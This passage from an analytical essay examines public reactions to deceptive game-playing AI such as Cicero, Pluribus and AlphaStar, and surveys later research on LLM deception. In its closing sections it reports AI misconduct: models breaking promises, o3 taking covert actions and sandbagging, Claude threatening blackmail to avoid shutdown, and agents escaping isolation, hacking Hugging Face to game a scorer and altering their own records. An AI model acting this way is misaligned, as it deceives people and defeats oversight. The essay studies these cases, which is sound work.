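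The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who plays Diplomacy, agreed that it was the scariest-sounding game to teach an AI. But Mowshowitz (2022), in *On the Diplomacy AI*, attributed much of Cicero's success to the league's conditions. Online players reveal their plans by writing at length to people they want as allies and curtly to those they are about to attack. Cicero could send detailed messages to all six opponents throughout the game. Five-minute turns left the humans little time to think, and the fixed end in game year 1908 rewarded late attacks on the leader, which humans are bad at planning.

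Mowshowitz's argument depended most on Cicero's anonymity. People hesitate to betray a human player, who may spend the rest of the game taking revenge. Cicero rarely retaliated, but its opponents couldn't know that, so it benefited from their fear of revenge without the disadvantages of taking it. Mowshowitz expected this advantage to disappear once people could recognise the bot, and he thought Cicero would do badly in a world championship with full-length turns. He also warned that AI systems acting in the real world would need a better way of handling such situations, or things would go very badly for them and for people.

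He "did not on net update much" because the surprises in each direction often cancelled out. He conceded that the news was somewhat scarier than not, since Diplomacy had seemed harder for AI than it turned out to be. The news also lowered his opinion of Meta.

Mowshowitz probably underestimated Cicero's planning, which was one of his reasons for discounting it. After watching a video of one game between a human and six bots, he called it "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy". One of Cicero's developers replied in a comment on Mowshowitz's Substack that expert players generally considered its tactics and strategy extremely strong and saw more room for improvement in its dialogue. Wongkamjan and colleagues later reached a similar view.

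Readers of his post were divided. One called Cicero the most depressing AI news they could remember, because Meta presented it as something to be proud of. Another was struck that a single system could combine language, bargaining and planning better than the average human. A third thought it made little sense to call Cicero's behaviour deception. They compared it to the computer in the strategy game Civilization rolling dice to decide whether to break a peace treaty, and considered it just as remote from real life.

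One reader compared Cicero and AlphaStar to a robot that beats humans in a race and turns out to have four wheels and an engine. Another replied that this misses the danger, which lies in the machine's superiority, whether or not people think the contest was fair. I think both have a point. Someone who wants to know how well Cicero reasons should discount the help it got from talking to six people at once. But a program that manipulated people outside a game could have the same advantage, and its victims would be unable to take it away. Another comment made this point about Bostrom's treacherous turn, imagining a future AI that talks to every important person in the world at once.

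Another reader thought that people who knew about AI safety shouldn't learn much from Cicero, but had found it "quite effective at making unaware people update toward 'AI is scary'". This is only one person's experience, but if it was typical, Cicero may have been most informative to the people least likely to hear about it.

### A victory for design or for scale?

Three days after Cicero was announced, Gary Marcus, the sceptic whom the BBC had quoted about AlphaStar, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, assessed it in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. They called the results "genuinely impressive" and praised Cicero for connecting language and action more deeply than any earlier AI system. But they stressed that people had designed much of it by hand. Specialists had divided the work among many modules and prepared training data to address particular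 faults, such as miscounting the units on the board. Some parts were "neurosymbolic", meaning they combined neural networks with explicit symbols, such as the notation for a move.

This made Cicero hard to adapt. DeepMind's AlphaZero learns Go entirely through self-play, so its developers would only need to run the training again to teach it to play on a slightly larger board. Marcus and Davis thought a new map or new rules would mean retraining Cicero almost from scratch, after waiting for humans to play another 125,000 games.

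They also asked whether people should worry about an AI that manipulates others, a fear that a friend had raised "perhaps half-seriously". They never answered directly. The closest they came was to judge Cicero's prospects outside Diplomacy "somewhat limited".

The writer Gwern disagreed with Marcus about what had made Cicero possible. According to Mowshowitz, Gwern argued that the scaling hypothesis had predicted AI's success at Diplomacy, while researchers working on the game had not. The hypothesis holds that neural networks keep gaining new abilities as developers make them bigger and train them on more data. Mowshowitz sided with Marcus because he thought how Meta had built Cicero mattered more than who had predicted when AI would succeed.

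The dispute matters for whether Cicero was a warning. If its abilities came mainly from scale, developers could expect similar ones in any sufficiently large language model, whether they wanted them or not. If they came from careful design, a machine that could negotiate and betray would appear only where experts set out to build one. Later work gives Gwern's side some support. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, describes software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game, including negotiations, without special training. But playing the game is much easier than playing it as well as Cicero did, and the models still need that software to present the game to them.

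### How early were the results?

The best forecast for Diplomacy comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. His *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published on 6 August 2021, is a year-by-year story of how he thought AI might develop. In it, AI systems play Diplomacy "as well as human experts" in 2025. Cicero arrived in November 2022, two to three years earlier. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists this among the story's few misses.

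How early Cicero was depends on whether it met the forecast's description. It finished in the top 10% of a league with short turns, against people who did not know it was an AI. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that Cicero was "kind of cheating" because it relied on anonymity. He also called his account of how AI agents would develop "totally wrong". He had expected developers to train large language models on games such as Diplomacy and then turn them into assistants, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead.

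Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when AI will be *superhuman* at Diplomacy, which is a higher standard. The question, *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman*, opened in July 2022, four months before Cicero. In December 2024 the median forecast was November 2025, but by August 2025 the forecast had moved to November 2026. Forecasters evidently didn't think Cicero had met that standard. The delay may be due more to a lack of effort than to difficulty, because few laboratories have much reason to work on an obscure board game. Gwern thought the main news about Cicero was that Meta had bothered to build it.

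It is harder to say whether AlphaStar came earlier than expected. Korzekwa records that in March 2018 Vinyals, who led the work, didn't know whether DeepMind's agent could beat the best humans at StarCraft. It beat Komincz nine months later. Vinyals was in a position to know, so his doubt is meaningful, but he didn't predict a date to compare with the result. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. This was slow progress overall, although DeepMind had announced its project only two years before AlphaStar beat Komincz.

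Any StarCraft forecast, including one from a survey of experts, would also have to specify what counts as success. AlphaStar beat one professional, outranked 99.8% of players and won a short series against a world champion at different times and under different conditions. An expert who predicted that AI would reliably beat the best players, even after they had studied its habits, could reasonably say in late 2019 that this hadn't happened yet.

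### Expected, or dismissed as too narrow?

Specialists stayed calm, perhaps because they already expected such results. Or they may have been surprised but decided that the systems were too narrow to matter.

There is little evidence that they expected the results. Mowshowitz admitted that he had made no prediction, and guessed that if asked about Diplomacy in general, he would have said it would be hard. One of his readers thought they might have put the chance of success at 30–45% a few weeks earlier, which would make Cicero's success only mildly surprising. But this reader made the estimate after learning the result, when people can easily overestimate how likely they would have thought it. Kokotajlo did write down a forecast, but the date he predicted was years too late.

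The systems' narrowness is a much better documented explanation, because people cited it at the time. They pointed to AlphaStar's poor building placement, Cicero's five-minute turns and anonymous opponents, and the amount of work Meta's specialists had done by hand. These are good reasons to think neither system was close to general intelligence. They are less relevant to whether training a system to win can teach it to mislead people, since a narrow system can be evidence of that too.

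Some specialists probably expected the deception they saw. In Kokotajlo's story, researchers ask the Diplomacy programs whether they will betray them, and the programs often lie. He also predicted the reaction: "But it's Diplomacy, they are literally trained to lie, so no one cares."

That would have been a good reason to ignore a program trained to lie, but Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, and it broke its word anyway. Mowshowitz noticed both facts but discussed them as tactics. He thought Cicero's reluctance to mislead on purpose was a weakness, because an opponent who knew about it could ask about its plans every turn.

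## Why did systems that planned and misled cause so little alarm?

Kokotajlo's explanation, that lying is part of the game, may also be why people stayed calm about the real systems, but there are at least six other possible explanations. The systems could only play their games. Critics disputed some of the victories. The developers stressed cooperation and honesty. Machines had already beaten people at so many games that one more win was hardly news. The systems harmed nobody, and few people could try them. Finally, ChatGPT came out and drew public attention away from them.

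Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. Something that happened in November 2022 can't explain why people were calm in 2019. If people later reacted differently to the same system, something that changed in the meantime must be part of the cause.

### ChatGPT and the news of November 2022

Attention to ChatGPT cannot be the reason two of the three systems caused little alarm. AlphaStar made its debut three years and ten months before ChatGPT, and the Pluribus paper appeared three years and four months before it. No AI product drew attention comparable to ChatGPT's in those years, but journalists and officials still did not become alarmed about a bluffing poker program.

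ChatGPT came out eight days after Cicero, too late to explain why the first reaction included so little alarm. If it had cut short a growing alarm, there should be signs of that alarm in those eight days, but the launch stories were mostly admiring. The sharpest warning, Toyama's, was still spreading the day after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT may have prevented a slower reaction, such as a reporter spending December on the transcripts of Cicero's games.

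Cicero also competed for attention with news unrelated to AI. Meta announced on 9 November that it would lay off 11,000 employees. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy two days later, and the football World Cup opened on 20 November, two days before Meta presented Cicero. With so much other news, readers could easily overlook a program that plays an obscure board game. However, another Meta AI system readily attracted critics that month.

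### The Galactica comparison

That system was Galactica, a language model for scientists. Meta released it on 15 November, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*. Meta said Galactica could write scientific papers and encyclopedia-style articles with references and formulas, and put a public demo online. Users complained that it produced biased text and what Silicon Republic described as pseudo-science that looked real. The developers paused the demo on 17 November, in a statement that *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces. Meta announced Cicero five days later.

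Critics were still discussing Galactica after Cicero's launch. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, an article dated 29 November, called its output "alarmingly plausible nonsense" and compared the episode to the failure of Microsoft's racist chatbot. So the press was publishing criticism of AI that month, some of it already aimed at Meta. One report on Cicero, ForkLog's *Meta's AI outperforms humans in the classic board game Diplomacy*, ends by noting that Meta had just withdrawn a system accused of generating fakes and misinformation, but does not address whether Cicero had told anyone anything false.

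Access is one obvious difference between the two systems. Anyone could type a question into Galactica, get an absurd answer and post a picture of it within minutes. Meta published Cicero's code but said at the launch that researchers had to submit a proposal to get the data. To catch Cicero breaking a promise, someone had to read a long conversation and compare it with the moves that followed.

But Galactica was also presented as a tool for scientists, who need true statements, whereas Cicero played a game in which people expect lies. Critics might have attacked Galactica and ignored Cicero for that reason even if both had been equally easy to try. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference in reaction came from ease of access and how much from intended use. Galactica also caused a different kind of alarm. Critics complained about its false and offensive text, and hardly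 anyone feared that it would act against its makers.

AlphaStar suggests that public access to a system isn't enough to cause alarm. Ordinary players faced it on the European server in 2019, but they had little obvious reason to be frightened, because it was an unusual opponent in a game they had chosen to play.

### One more win for the machines

By 2019, some people were tired of AI victories at games. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told Wired after AlphaStar's debut that "beating humans at games has gotten boring" and that this result had been a matter of time. Tangermann's *StarCraft Champion Trounced by AI* brought the remark to a wider audience. Rock Paper Shotgun classed AlphaStar as "computer beats human at thing computers could not previously beat humans at" news. Windows Central's *Google's 'DeepMind' AI destroys professional StarCraft II players* began by saying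 that readers had probably heard about computers facing professional gamers lately.

If these systems caused little alarm because AI victories in games had become routine, an earlier victory should have had a greater effect, and AlphaGo's did. Its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 drew enormous attention in East Asia. Two days after the match ended, South Korea's government announced that it would spend about a trillion won on AI research over five years. The Chinese military also took note. People evidently don't dismiss a result just because it comes from a game.

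Tiredness with milestones is only one possible reason why AlphaStar made less of an impression than AlphaGo, because the two matches differed in many other ways. Go has had great prestige in East Asia for centuries, and Lee was a celebrity in South Korea. He played AlphaGo live over a week, and nobody knew who would win. StarCraft has a large following in South Korea too, but AlphaStar's first opponents were a German and a Pole, and DeepMind broadcast its ten wins more than a month after the last one.

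AlphaGo also drew more attention than alarm, as this section uses the word. The governments that reacted feared falling behind in AI, and investing more was a sensible response to that fear. AlphaGo played a game with no hidden information and deceived nobody. Even its famous victory over a national hero did not lead officials to ask whether developers could control such systems.

The idea that such results had become routine explains the reaction to Cicero especially poorly, because no earlier program had reached the top tenth of a human league by negotiating in ordinary language. Reporters recognised that this was new and were impressed rather than bored.

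### Did disputes over the victories matter?

Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?* relays Ars Technica's verdict that "it wasn't an entirely fair fight", mainly because AlphaStar had bursts of superhuman speed. A reader could conclude that AlphaStar had won through an unfair advantage and stop worrying.

If this explanation is right, the least disputed victory should have caused the most alarm. That was probably Pluribus's, since doubts about its margin of error never caused a public quarrel. But Pluribus caused no more alarm than AlphaStar, whose victory was the most disputed. Vice's headline about AlphaStar was the most openly anxious one about any of the launches.

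DeepMind's second, fairer test prompted Walsh to warn in The Conversation about autonomous weapons, but it did not lead him to take AlphaStar's possible feints more seriously.

The disputes were about skill. If a program misleads people, it makes little difference whether it clicks too fast. At most, the argument over speed gave people something else to discuss.

### Permission to lie

The remaining explanations concern the systems themselves and how their makers described them. Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion who had worked on Cicero, praised it in The Register for never softening its approach or seeking revenge. In ForkLog's version, he calls it ruthless in carrying out its strategy, but not in a way that annoys other players. This is a compliment from one Diplomacy player about another, though it would be troubling to hear about a business partner.

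All three systems may have caused little alarm because deception is legitimate in games, or because the systems could do nothing except play games. Meta AI wrote that Cicero "is only capable of playing Diplomacy", and Brown had said much the same about his poker program. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both apply to every program that only plays games. One way to separate them would be to look at reactions to a general-purpose system that misleads people in a game, or a narrow one that misleads them somewhere else.

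The developers' emphasis on cooperation can explain only part of the calm. Meta AI presented Diplomacy as "a game about people rather than pieces", in which a program needs empathy and must build relationships. It reported that human players often preferred working with Cicero to working with one another. Its post didn't mention betrayal, for which the game is notorious. But in the same post, Meta AI boasted that Pluribus had out-bluffed the best humans. Pluribus's developers never hid the bluffing or presented it as cooperation, and people stayed just as calm.

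### The "master of deception" of 2024

Cicero was in the news again eighteen months after its launch, when *Patterns* published Park and colleagues' survey on 10 May 2024. The coverage included Live Science's *'Master of deception'*, which took its headline from Park's press statement that Meta's AI "had learned to be a master of deception". The article opens with researchers' warnings that AI systems could defraud people, tamper with elections and eventually "go rogue".

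This is the best natural comparison available, because Cicero had not changed. Its games had ended in October 2022. It still played only Diplomacy, where the rules allowed lying, and it had no victims outside the game. None of these facts alone explains why the tone was so different in 2024.

Several other things had changed:

- Critics with no stake in Cicero's success were now describing it. In 2022 the main account had come from Meta.
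- Park's statement gave journalists a short, memorable accusation, and it reached them along with a paper in a scientific journal.
- Park and colleagues had picked out excerpts from the games. A reader can understand a lie about being on the phone with a girlfriend without knowing the rules of Diplomacy.
- Cicero now appeared alongside evidence about other systems, including the digital organisms that had "played dead" in a safety test.
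- The public had been using chatbots for more than a year.

Live Science's article is an example of how much that last change may have mattered. A line under its headline reads that large language models "have mastered the art of deception when competing with humans in games". Of the three systems, only Cicero contained a language model. AlphaStar and Pluribus had no more to do with chatbots in 2024 than in 2019, but readers could now take the two systems' feints and bluffs as news about the chatbots they used at work.

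Since all these changes came together, the comparison can't show which of them mattered most. Park and colleagues had released the survey in August 2023, nine months before *Patterns* published it, so a simple count of news stories from both months might help. The excerpts were already available that August, and ChatGPT was already famous. If few journalists wrote about the survey then, the journal and the press statement probably explain the later attention. If many did, the excerpts and the public's experience with chatbots are more likely causes.

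Some launch headlines in 2022 had already mentioned deception, so the contrast with that year is also less sharp than it looks. The main change was that writers stopped treating deception as a sign of skill.

The more alarmed coverage was no more accurate. Live Science states as fact that AlphaStar tricked its opponents with fake troop movements, but nobody has demonstrated this. It also calls the three systems' behaviour "cheating at games", although bluffs, feints and broken promises are all within the rules. The one outside expert it quotes, a software executive, says that AI deceives people because developers design it to serve business purposes, so even this article ends with the familiar worry about what companies do with AI.

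Meta responded to the criticism by saying that Cicero was purely a research project, that its models were trained solely to play Diplomacy and that the company had no plans to use them in its products. This answers the fear that Cicero might deceive someone outside the game, but not the questions of whether it broke its word to the people it played against or whether "largely honest" was a fair description. In 2022, Meta AI had written that Cicero could only play Diplomacy, but in the same sentence it called the technology behind Cicero "relevant to many real world applications", such as an assistant that teaches someone a skill over a long conversation.

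### Do examples of AI deception change people's minds?

An experiment could separate these explanations better than comparing headlines. Researchers would give randomly chosen readers different accounts of an AI that breaks a promise, then measure how worried they were. None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 considered here did this for deception in a game, but some came close.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, though it addressed a different question. It tested whether describing AI in human terms affects what readers think of it, and found little or no effect. To check that a text could change people's views in one sitting, the researchers also gave a group of Americans seven or eight pages of warnings about AI. The 97 people who passed a reading test read, among other things, that Cicero had learned to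 make false promises and betray its allies although its developers had trained it to be honest. They also read about a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude, running a fictional company's email, threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down.

Afterwards, these readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, a tenth of the scale's range. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The evidence for both changes was strong.

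The result on losing control of AI is harder to interpret, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. The earlier statements were mild, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones were stronger, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among those who read the warnings, which the researchers class as inconclusive, but it fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points in the four groups that read neutral texts. This suggests that the warnings did raise concern about control, though the researchers did not report a test of this comparison.

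These figures don't show what Cicero contributed, because the passage about it is two sentences long. A vivid blackmail threat may account for most of the effect.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers weaker but more direct evidence. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held focus groups in July and August 2026 to test which arguments for regulating AI people found convincing. In July, it supported the case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's AI agents, which had escaped a closed test environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified.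 The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

Engagious gives no figures for the effect or the number of participants. The August groups seem to have been different people from the July groups, since Engagious doesn't say they were the same, and it had also rewritten other parts of the script. Still, the effect is what one would expect if people discount AI deception because it happens in a game and hurts nobody. The Hugging Face story involved a real company that had not agreed to take part in anything.

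Another study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), tested arguments rather than examples. It surveyed people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 people who answered both surveys raised their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The study had no comparison group, and people who attend such an event are hardly typical. But the pattern matches the LessWrong reader's impression that Cicero frightened newcomers to the subject more than people who already knew it.

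Being told about manipulation also seems to change how people judge it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden objective. Some saw labels that pointed out its manipulative tactics and explained what it might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without labels, and they considered the chatbot less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned. Park and colleagues did something loosely similar for readers of Cicero's messages. However, the experiment measured opinions of only one chatbot, and all its participants experienced the manipulation first-hand.

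People seldom act even on explicit warnings about losing control of AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would be most likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Deception was not among the themes. The ranking is relative, so a low position doesn't mean that people are unconcerned. In polls, around 60% say they worry about losing control of AI.

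Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to press for regulation, so they had an interest in finding out what works. They also report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after ChatGPT's release, despite well-publicised warnings from leading figures in AI. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots spread in August 2025. If direct warnings of extinction had so little effect, it would have been surprising for a board game program to alarm the public.

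### Which explanations hold up?

The evidence supports the following order. It is a judgement, and the first three are close together.

| Explanation | Systems it could explain | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The systems could do nothing else | All three | Strong |
| Games make deception legitimate | All three | Fairly strong |
| They harmed nobody, and few people could try them | All three | Moderate |
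| Developers stressed cooperation and honesty | Cicero | Moderate |
| Game victories had become routine | Mainly AlphaStar | Moderate for attention, weak for alarm |
| Critics disputed the victories | Mainly AlphaStar | Weak |
| ChatGPT took the attention | Cicero | Weak |

Narrowness ranks first among the explanations because people gave it as their reason at the time, and because it can also help explain why reactions changed in 2024. Cicero was still narrow, but it no longer looked that way to readers who associated it with chatbots that could discuss anything. The rules of Diplomacy, however, excused lying just as much in 2024 as in 2022. That excuse seems to work only until someone describes the behaviour as lying rather than good play.

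The lack of alarm may have been justified, although all seven explanations treat it as odd. Any competent poker program bluffs, so Pluribus's bluffs gave a reasonable person little reason to change their estimate of the danger. Cicero seems to have broken promises about as often per game as the humans it played with. None of the three systems could pursue a goal outside its game, and none is known to have misled its developers. Even Mowshowitz, who was worried about AI, hardly changed his mind after studying Cicero. A public that had panicked over a poker program in 2019 might also have paid less attention to a more serious incident later.

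This is a strong case, and for AlphaStar and Pluribus it is convincing. But while it shows that people were right not to be alarmed, it does less to explain why they weren't. Most people had never heard of these systems, and those who had read about them rarely got the information they needed to judge the danger.

The case for calm is weaker for Cicero, because Meta had made a specific claim about its honesty that outsiders could check. People could have stayed calm without taking that claim on trust. Reading the transcripts would have been a proportionate response, but it took nine months for Park and colleagues to publish what they found in them.

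## Did later AI systems bear the warning out?

One of the main reasons people gave for staying calm about Cicero was that it could only play Diplomacy, which isn't true of general-purpose language models. Since 2025, researchers have tested many of these models in games of negotiation, bluffing and hidden identity, mostly without training them for the game. These tests show whether systems that nobody built to bluff or betray will do it anyway. Other evidence is needed to tell whether such systems also mislead people outside games, and whether they do it for the same reason as Pluribus.

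### Promises at the Diplomacy board

Duffy and colleagues wrote software that describes the Diplomacy board in words, lists the legal moves and passes messages between players. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 came first. But the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The models never played against humans or Cicero, so their scores don't show whether any of them could match Cicero.

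To see whether the models kept their word, Duffy and colleagues took eight games from each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked whether France's next orders fulfilled them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. It depended heavily on what the model had promised:

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
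|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic drawbacks of keeping promises, because they broke the ones that would most have limited their freedom. Incompetence could explain part of this pattern. The models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. The second judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that meant to help an ally but wrote an invalid order would appear to have broken its promise. The models mostly managed to stay neutral, which requires no order. The judging was also only moderately consistent, with 84% agreement on a sample of 50 messages.

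These rates can't be compared with the much lower 0.76% that Wongkamjan and colleagues counted for Cicero, because that figure is a share of all Cicero's messages, including greetings, while the newer figures are shares of promises.

The models also played differently. One of the project's builders wrote in the online publication Every that o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. They played by the same rules, so the rules alone don't explain how much a model betrays its allies.

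### Reading the player's plans

A transcript couldn't show whether Cicero was already planning to attack England when it promised support. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had better evidence of intent, because its AI players wrote down their reasoning as they played. They played a simplified version of Risk in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective, sees only nearby territory, and can make private deals that nothing enforces. Forty people from a university played 82 games, with three language models as opponents in each game. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with only models playing.

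A negotiation counted as deceptive if a model's written reasoning showed that it had sent a deceptive message. This happened in 20% of negotiations for a mixed group of models and 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest. In one game, the model playing Yellow pretended to forgive Blue for a betrayal, rebuilt their alliance to exploit Blue's support, and betrayed Blue on turn 17 to win. Written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model reaches a decision, but this is much stronger evidence of premeditated deception than anyone has produced for Cicero.

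The models nevertheless kept 70% of their agreements, compared with 65% for the humans, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 78%, clearly more than the humans did. A player can keep a deal while hiding the goal that makes the deal dangerous for its partner, so counting broken promises would have missed much of this deception.

Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as the humans (45% of games, compared with 42%), without a specialised planner like Cicero's. The mixed group won 22%. When the researchers told the models in this group to deceive others when necessary, their win rate in a larger set of games rose from 22% to 33%. Telling them to bargain harder raised it almost as much, to 31%, so deception was not the only way to improve their play.

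Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, used much simpler games to isolate the decision to break a promise. In one, diners publicly announce whether they will order a cheap or an expensive meal, then order privately and split the bill equally. Suppose that four diners have all promised to order cheaply. A cheap meal costs 10 and is worth 12 to the person who eats it, while an expensive one costs 30 and is worth 20. If everyone keeps the promise, each diner gains 12 − 10 = 2. If one orders the expensive meal, the bill rises to 60 and each person pays 15. That diner now gains 20 − 15 = 5, and the others lose 3 each. (The figures are invented.)

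Across six such games, nine models broke their promises in an average of 56.6% of situations. Most of the models usually didn't mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. This resembles Cicero, which abandoned commitments without keeping track of them. But Shi and colleagues had assigned the promises so that every model would face the same choices, and a model that ignores an announcement someone else wrote for it isn't necessarily being dishonest. The figure therefore shows that the models gave little weight to a stated commitment, but not how often they would break one of their own.

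### Worse at poker than Pluribus

Language models know a great deal about bluffing but are still bad at it. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against a specialised program trained through self-play, and every model lost. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave newer models advice written by expert players and chosen by software to fit each situation. This cut the losses by roughly half to three fifths.

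| Player | Big blinds lost per thousand hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |
| A program that folds whenever it can't check | 646 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert advice | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert advice | 57 |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would have done better by folding. Models have improved quickly since then, but even with advice, the best one lost about as much as strong professionals usually hope to win. Pluribus played a different form of poker, so its results don't belong in the table.

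Provost and colleagues explain the losses by how the models reason about the hand they hold and what it might earn, without seeming to consider all the hands they could be holding. Pluribus considered all of them, which kept its bets from giving its cards away. In one common situation, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its best hands, so an alert opponent would know to fold. The models also sometimes misread their own cards.

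Li and colleagues' advice included instructions on when to bluff, which Pluribus had learned without such instructions. Language models can learn the idea of bluffing from poker books and forums, but they lack the calculation that makes bluffing profitable.

### Empty threats and hidden killers

*Age of LLM* (2026) comes closest to AlphaStar's situation. It describes a two-player war game in which models can't see the whole map, and their instructions contained little beyond the rules. In the closing stages, 28% of the losing models' messages made threats the models couldn't carry out, though an empty threat from a player who is about to lose may have little to do with strategy. The models also announced building a silo much less often than building tanks (14% against 41%). That could be concealment, but the researchers concede that the models may have forgotten to mention it, or that the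 timing of the moves may have mattered.

In the game *Among Us*, a few impostors hide among a spaceship's crew while the rest of the crew try to identify them. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 of these games played between language models. The impostors used vague or evasive statements more often than outright lies. They deceived more when other players pressured them, but the deception rarely helped them win.

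*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) gives a less reassuring result for Mafia, a similar game with secret killers. The researchers asked a language model to read transcripts and guess who the killers were. It did worse on 35 games between AI players than on games between humans. The researchers conclude that language models deceive better than people do in such games, but they used only a language model to detect the killers, and a human reader might notice different clues.

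Developers have begun deliberately testing for deception in games. In February 2026, Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced that Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle were adding poker and Werewolf, also known as Mafia, to their public contests between models. Kelly presents Werewolf partly as safety research, because it lets researchers study how well a model deceives without the risks of real use.

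### Covert behaviour and persuasion outside games

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They gave models tasks with opportunities for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13% of cases. After OpenAI trained it to reason about rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4%.

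Some of that improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. They often wrote that they probably were, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely. So o3, unlike the game systems, sometimes had the awareness of its overseers that the classic argument assumes, though this doesn't mean it had goals to protect.

AI's ability to persuade has improved more clearly since Cicero, which persuaded people only about half as often as they persuaded one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human experts in almost 19,000 conversations. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it in writing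 with a person or an AI.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

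The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Coaching the debaters to face the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. When the researchers slowed the AI and limited it to human-length replies, it did no better than the coached debaters. Mowshowitz had made a similar point about Cicero.

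This study weakens the reassurance that machines are poor at persuading people. An AI system that tried to mislead someone in writing could now do so more persuasively than most people could. But the study doesn't show that the AI deceived anyone, because a long and accurate answer can also persuade people.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious evidence from outside games comes from OpenAI's tests. In July 2026, OpenAI gave cybersecurity exercises to tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves). It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

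Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by accident. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them instead of reporting the problem, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Some also altered the records of their own actions. The investigators found such changes, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they checked.

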